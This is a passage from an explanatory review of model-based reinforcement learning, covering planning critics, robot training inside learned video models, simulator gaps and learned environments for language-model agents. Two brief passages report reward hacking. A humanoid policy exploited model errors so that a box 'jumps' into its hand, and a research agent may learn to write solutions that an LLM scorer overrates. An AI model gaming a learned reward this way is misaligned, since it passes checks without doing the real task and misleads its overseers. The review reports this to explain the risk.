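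Overestimation by the critics is a better explanation. When the planner collected the data, MR.Q's critic overestimated returns in nearly every environment. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns less overall, but it did overestimate them on the tasks where planning also hurt TD-MPC2.

Chang and colleagues built MRS.Q to reduce the overestimates. It trains ten critics and uses their lowest estimate, both in the training targets and at the end of each imagined plan. The table shows average scores after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, a model-free agent, and the others are fractions of 1,000 points.

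| Agent | Plans when acting | Gym | DMC | Humanoid | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q's largest gain over MR.Q is on the humanoid with hands, so planning can be useful even when there are many action dimensions. Some of this gain may come from extra critics, since MRS.Q has ten and MR.Q has two. With only two critics, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands and by 0.63 in Gym. It fell by only 0.04 on DMC, where MR.Q without planning did slightly better than MRS.Q.

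BMPC instead trains its policy to imitate the planner. It has the highest DMC score in the table but does less well on the humanoid tasks. Chang and colleagues suggest that the planner is a poor target because its choices change much faster during training than a policy network's.

In *GEM-MPC*, Serra-Gomez and Moerland (2026) try to make imitation more reliable by filtering the plans the agent learns from. The agent stores each plan it makes, but later imitates it only if the current critic rates the plan's action at least as highly as the imitating policy's action. The share of plans that pass soon falls below half and ends up around 20%, which supports the concern that old plans go out of date. The agent also runs two MPPI searches, one guided by a policy that copies the planner and one by a policy that looks for better actions nearby, and carries out the plan with the higher predicted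 return.

On 14 tasks with a humanoid that has 61 action dimensions, GEM-MPC achieved a combined return of 762.5, compared with 728.0 for PO-MPC, an earlier method that regularly recomputes its old plans. This difference is weak evidence of a better policy, because each task had five runs and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence that GEM-MPC needs less computation is clearer, since training took 9.2 hours instead of 14.0. Both of its policies also seem useful, because the return fell to 605.0 or 667.5 when the agent had only one of them.

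### Gradients, skills and trained policies

A planner can also improve a plan by taking the gradient through a differentiable model, as described earlier for policies. In the additive example, one forward and one backward pass give the right direction for all 80 numbers, whereas CEM needs 300 rollouts to get a noisy estimate. But following the gradient can lead to a poor local optimum, and there is no useful gradient when small changes to the plan don't affect the score, as when a robot's hand is too far away to touch an object. CEM and MPPI need only scores, so they can still work when the score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

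A planner can also search over sequences of skills, which are larger units than single actions. Choosing four skills in order from a library of ten gives only 10,000 sequences, few enough to check them all. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) searches for the sequence of learned robot skills most likely to succeed. The planner still has to choose details such as where to grasp an object, and it can't produce a movement that none of its skills allows.

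Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, search over regions of the state space instead. Their method, ALPS, learns a latent space in which distance reflects how long a random walk takes to go from one state to another and back. It groups nearby states into regions, finds a route through them with a standard shortest-path algorithm, and uses CEM only to reach the next region. A policy that imitates the logged data guides CEM's sampling. ALPS outperformed commonly used model-free methods on a selection of offline goal-reaching tasks.

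The agent can also skip planning when it acts and use a trained policy, as DreamerV3 and MR.Q do. The policy then needs only one network evaluation per action, while PILOT's planner took about 10 seconds per plan to reach its best success rate on one of the real-robot tasks. MR.Q's results suggest that skipping planning loses little performance on DMC. But a planner may work better in unfamiliar situations. When Han and colleagues started their simulated car far from the demonstrated routes, the planning agent reached the goal from many more positions than the trained policy. This advantage was smaller but remained when the agent had to learn its model.

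### Large sets of discrete actions

Tree search has a similar problem when there are too many discrete actions to consider. MuZero compares every available action at each point in its tree, which is impossible for a body with 3.5 billion combinations of joint torques. Sampled tree search draws a small number of actions, perhaps 20, from the policy network and compares only those. In the search formula, it also replaces each action's policy probability with that action's share of the draws. Otherwise the search would favour likely actions twice, once when drawing them and again when choosing among them.

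As with PILOT, the result depends on which actions the policy proposes. If the policy gives the best action a probability of 5%, 20 draws will include it 64% of the time. If the probability is 0.1%, they will include it only 2% of the time. When the best action is not among the 20 drawn, running more simulations on those actions cannot find it.

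## Evidence from robots and language-model agents

In benchmark experiments, simulated steps count as samples, but when the goal is a working robot, only the robot's own movements count. Steps in a simulator then require only computation, whether the simulator is code written by an engineer or a trained neural network.

### Learning to walk in an hour, or in 20 minutes

In 2022 two teams at the University of California, Berkeley each taught a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors, to walk by training directly on the hardware. Both teams sent their robot 20 commands per second.

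*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot with DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3 that also trains its policy on short latent rollouts. The robot started on its back, rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour, or 72,000 samples. In the same amount of time, the model-free method SAC learned only to roll over. The researchers then started pushing the DreamerV2-trained robot, and within ten more minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

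Two months later, *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) reported that an A1 learned to walk in about 20 minutes, with fewer than 20,000 samples and no world model. The method was a version of SAC that makes 20 critic updates per real step and regularises the critic to keep this heavy reuse of data from degrading it. All four runs on flat ground succeeded. The robot also learned to walk on a foam mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

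The model-free learner used less than a third as many samples, but it had an easier task. A ready-made policy put the robot back on its feet after each fall, whereas Wu and colleagues' robot had to learn to roll over and stand up. Smith and colleagues also limited how far each joint could move, and in their simulated tests the agent made no progress without this limit. They tuned such choices in a simulator, and the 20,000 samples do not include that work. Wu and colleagues show only one training run.

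The two papers show that a robot can learn to walk within an hour without a world model. Neither team ran both methods on the same task with equally careful tuning, so the results don't show which method needs fewer samples. SAC's failure in *DayDreamer* also looks less like a limit of model-free learning, since a better-tuned related algorithm did so well on the same hardware.

Wu and colleagues had stronger evidence for world models on two robot arms, which had to find objects in camera images and move them between bins. With Dreamer, the first arm moved 2.5 objects per minute after 8 hours of training, close to human performance with a joystick. The second moved 3.1 per minute after 10 hours, comparable to human performance with a joystick. On the first arm, the model-free methods Rainbow and PPO learned only to pick up a ball and drop it in the same bin. This earned no net reward, because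 the arm received +1 for grasping the ball and −1 for dropping it in the same bin, while moving it to the other bin earned +10. On a small wheeled robot that received a reward at every step, however, the model-free DrQ-v2 did about as well as Dreamer.

### Practising inside learned video models

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them mainly to imitate human demonstrations. A robot trained this way often can't recover from a small mistake, because the demonstrators rarely made one. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery, but on real hardware it requires many failed attempts, with someone resetting the scene each time. Researchers have begun training video models that predict what the robot's cameras would see after a given sequence of actions, so that the policy can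 learn from simulated mistakes instead of real ones.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, did this with a two-armed robot, starting from a pretrained policy called π0.5. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained policies from scratch inside their models, without imitation learning. The table gives success rates on the real robots, from 20 attempts per task for *RISE* and 10 for Amigo and colleagues.

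| Task | Real robot data for the task | Before | After | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE: sorting bricks on a conveyor | 3,063 demonstrations, 610 policy attempts | 35% | 85% | 50% (offline RL) |
| RISE: packing a backpack | 2,478 demonstrations, 507 policy attempts | 30% | 85% | 50% (human corrections) |
| RISE: closing a box | 2,286 demonstrations, 524 policy attempts, 540 corrections | 35% | 95% | 60% (offline RL) |
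| Amigo: pushing a T-shaped block | 4 hours | – | 90% | 10% (PPO in the same model) |
| Amigo: four-legged robot pushing a cube | 12 hours | – | 90% | 60% (imitation, judged more leniently) |
| Amigo: humanoid lifting a box | 20.9 hours | – | 80% | 70% (imitation) |

RISE's video model predicts the views from three cameras for the next 50 actions, or about 1.7 seconds. A second network estimates how far the task has progressed in each predicted image. The advantage of those actions is the average predicted progress minus the progress at the start. The policy trains on actions labelled with their advantages, and when it controls the robot, it is conditioned on the highest advantage. Each predicted rollout starts from a recorded real state and lasts at most two rounds of prediction, to limit compounding error.

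An ablation on the brick task tested how much the imagined experience contributed. Without it, the policy succeeded 35% of the time. Training on new actions proposed by the policy raised this to 40%, and adding the images that the model predicted after those actions raised it to 70%. The same system reached 85% in the main test. The offline baseline, RECAP, stayed between 30% and 50% even after 50,000 extra updates, so more training alone did not explain the gain.

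These results show that imagined practice got more out of data the team had already collected. They do not show that RISE can learn from little data, since each task had about 3,000 real episodes or more. Real data was also essential during the practice itself. In another ablation on the brick task, success fell from 50% to 5% when the researchers cut the share of recorded data in training from 60% to 10%.

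The savings also required a lot of computation. Pretraining the video model took about seven days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and adapting it to a task took three more days on eight. Yang and colleagues describe this as moving the main bottleneck from physical interaction to computation.

### A box that jumps into the robot's hand

Amigo and colleagues compute the policy gradient through a model, as described earlier. Computing gradients through a large video model takes a great deal of compute, so they use the large model to generate the images and a small latent model, evaluated along the same trajectory, to compute the gradients. When the small model also generated the trajectory, the resulting policies failed every attempt on all three robots.

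The paper reports that its method has much better "sample efficiency" than PPO, but the samples it counts are imagined steps, 4 million for its method and 25 to 48 million for PPO. Both methods trained in the same model, so they used the same real data. The comparison therefore shows that how a learner uses a model can matter greatly. On the block task, the paper's method succeeded nine times in ten with this model, while PPO succeeded once.

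At the robots' control rates, the real data comes to about 72,000 samples for the block, 216,000 for the cube and 750,000 for the humanoid. The figure for the block happens to equal the number of samples *DayDreamer* needed for walking.

The humanoid's policy also exploited errors in the model. It learned that moving its hand into a lifting pose made the box in the video jump into the hand. In another rollout, the box slid towards a hand that was nowhere near it. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, where these behaviors failed, and added the recordings to the model's training data. They repeated this seven times. The added recordings totaled 4.4 hours, about a fifth of all the robot data, so a fixed recording of past play was not enough for this task.

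### What 10 or 20 attempts can show

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95% for 17 successes in 20 attempts, and from 30% to 70% for 10 in 20. RISE therefore probably does better than its best baseline on the brick task, but its lead could be much smaller or larger than 35 points. With only ten attempts, the humanoid's lead over imitation (eight successes to seven) is almost no evidence of a real difference, but nine successes to PPO's one is strong evidence.

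The choice of baseline can affect a reported lead more than chance does. RISE's abstract reports a 45-point lead over RECAP on backpack packing. The same policy trained on human corrections did better than RECAP, which cuts the lead to 35 points. PPO and DSRL, which learned online on the real robot, mostly ended up worse than the policy they started from. But DSRL had only 80 real episodes, and Yang and colleagues set up these rival methods themselves. As with the two walking robots, a rival method can do much better when a team that believes in it does the tuning.

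A few experiments change only the model. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two video models, using the same starting policy and equal budgets for real interaction, imagined rollouts and training. Training with the proposed model, WorldSync, improved the policy on all four real-robot tasks. Training with the other, Ctrl-World, led to no improvement or a decline on two of them. Final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with WorldSync, or three to six more successes in 25 attempts. The individual differences are small, but WorldSync did better on every task, which suggests that practice in a poor model can be worthless.

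*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Most of this gain was needed just to match π0.5, which reached 61.4% without the method. The final lead over π0.5 was 13.7 points.

### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft has been used to test whether an agent can learn from recordings alone, with no new experience to correct its model. DreamerV3 found diamonds by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), its successor Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain them using only recorded play. It learned a video model from the recordings and practised inside that model before entering the real game. Hafner and colleagues note that experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, so the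 task requires a long series of correct actions.

In Minecraft, Dreamer 4 substantially outperformed VPT, an earlier offline agent from OpenAI, with a hundredth of the data. In its ablations, both the world model's features and its imagined steps helped. An imitation policy built on those features did better than one built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, or one trained from scratch. Training the policy on imagined steps then improved it further.

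This saves interaction with the environment, but people still had to play the recorded games. Dreamer 4 also has 2 billion parameters and trained on at least 256 of Google's TPU processors.

### The case for hand-built simulators

With a good simulator, PPO can train a walking robot without any real-world samples, even though it looks sample-inefficient on benchmarks. Smith and colleagues list two examples, both of which used PPO. Rudin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on 14.7 million steps in 20 minutes, or about 12,000 steps per second, and then ran the policy on the real robot. Kumar and colleagues trained an A1 controller on 1.2 billion steps, equivalent to about four and a half months of continuous walking, in one day. If the simulator already exists, this is more practical than collecting 20,000 samples on a real robot that falls repeatedly.

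A hand-built simulator has other advantages over a learned one. Thousands of copies can run at once, whereas RISE's video model takes almost two seconds to generate 25 sets of images. It also tracks the exact position of every object, so it can calculate rewards instead of estimating them from images. And its physics, though simplified, is consistent, so objects don't normally jump from one place to another.

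In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder is highly confident that the way to add reinforcement learning to robot training is to copy real scenes into a traditional simulator, train there and return to the real world. The argument compares robots with language models, which developers first trained to imitate huge amounts of text, then more carefully selected text, and finally trained with reinforcement learning to make them reliable at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Vedder places robots between the first two stages and considers it unworkable for people to keep correcting a robot on every new task.

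The analogy is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to matter for robots, but a weaker reason to prefer one kind of simulator over another. A program that checks a mathematical answer tests the real task, whereas a robot simulator tests an approximation of it, so a policy can succeed in simulation and fail on the robot.

### The gap between simulator and reality

Suppose a robot has to hold a 1 kg box between two fingers, and the simulator sets the coefficient of friction at 0.6. Each finger must press with at least 8.2 newtons. If the policy learns to press with 9 newtons but the real coefficient is 0.4, the box falls, because each finger would have to press with at least 12.3 newtons to hold it.

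A standard remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's settings during training. If friction varies between 0.3 and 0.8, the policy can learn to press with more than 16 newtons, which holds the box at every setting but might crush a soft box. The designer also has to guess the right range, and friction is only one of many uncertain quantities. Motors respond with a delay, objects bend, and rendered images differ from real camera images.

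Walking is well suited to simulation because it depends mostly on the robot's own body, which engineers can measure. Manipulation also depends on the objects being handled. Amigo and colleagues give folding a T-shirt and pulling the tab on an aluminium can as examples of tasks that are hard to simulate faithfully. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101*, writes that reinforcement learning has yet to deliver strong results in robot manipulation because accurate simulation is difficult.

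Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared the two kinds of simulator directly. They took one policy trained by imitation and improved it with reinforcement learning, either in SIMPLER, a hand-built simulator of the same robot arm, or in a learned video model. They then tested the resulting policies on real arms through AutoEval, a separate, automated public service. Their method got 50 attempts per task, more than in most of the other robot studies.

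| Task | Imitation only | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the learned model did better on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had trained on digital copies of the test scenes. However, the rewards differed. In the learned model, the reward came from a vision-language model that classified each attempt as a success or failure. In SIMPLER, the policy completed most tasks so rarely that a pass/fail reward gave it nothing to learn from, so the researchers used partial rewards for each step. That choice may explain some of the gap. SIMPLER's designers also built it to evaluate policies, so a simulator designed for training might do better.

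Practice in a learned model can be too narrow. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues trained the policy in the model from a single starting image of the drawer, without moving the robot again. The policy went from closing the drawer in 62% of trials to 100%, but generally got worse at the other tasks.

### Learned environments for language-model agents

Samples are also hard to collect for an agent that shops online or operates a computer. Each step may require a browser or a virtual machine. Some actions, such as deleting an item, are hard to undo, and many websites cannot be reset. However, the environment consists largely of text, so another language model may be able to predict how it responds to the agent's actions.

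In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a system called DreamGym on this idea. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on recorded steps from the real environments. The model takes the task, the history and the agent's latest action, and generates reasoning about what should happen, followed by the next state and the reward. It also looks up similar recorded steps to keep its predictions realistic. The same model generates new tasks based on ones where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

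The researchers used GRPO to train three agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the range of their success rates, in percent, on WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebArena (realistic websites).

| Training | Real steps taken by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 62–66 | 65–80 | 6–7 |
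| DreamGym only | 0 | 59–68 | 62–71 | 9–13 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 71–75 | 65–82 | 10–14 |

Training only in DreamGym roughly matched training in the real environment on WebShop. On ALFWorld it scored 3 to 9 points lower with GRPO and 2 to 8 points lower with PPO. Adding 5,000 real steps closed most of this gap. Across both algorithms, the combination beat training on 80,000 real steps in nine of twelve comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, and came within about a point in the other three.

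The table overstates the saving because its zero leaves out the recorded steps used to train DreamGym's model. If that training took 20,000 steps, the combined method would have used 25,000 in all, still less than a third of 80,000. A model trained on 10,000 steps was already good enough for an agent to pass 50% on WebShop.

On WebArena, agents trained with DreamGym did better than agents trained on the real websites, but every agent did badly. The paper's text gives the DreamGym agents a success rate above 30%, while the best result in its table is 14.5%. Part of DreamGym's advantage comes from the tasks it invents. Without them, its success rate fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, about the same as with training on the real websites. Agents trained on the real websites might also improve with a better choice of tasks.

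Later systems cover more environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one language model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web pages, Android phones and software engineering. The paper reports that agents trained in deliberately altered simulations outperformed agents trained only in real environments. A designer can make a simulated website fail in a particular way as often as the agent needs, while on a real site the agent might wait a long time to see that failure once. This benefit comes from control over the training conditions and would remain even if real steps were free.

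*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write and run experiments. A language model predicts how well each proposed solution would score, so the solution doesn't have to be run. Because the agent trains with GRPO, which compares solutions within a group, an error that affects them all equally does no harm. But if the model overrates only solutions that look sophisticated, the agent learns to write them. The predicting model and the agent have the same underlying network, so they may well make the same mistakes, and a solution based on such a mistake could get a high score.

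Replaying the actions an agent chose in simulation in the real environment can reveal such errors. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) applies this test to Trace2Env, which simulates an environment by consulting a written guide and keeping a record of what the agent has changed. Across nine environments, Trace2Env predicted the next observation better than ordinary prompted language models, and in longer interactions more of the agent's actions remained valid on replay. The record matters because a simulated shop that omits an item already in the basket can make every later step wrong.
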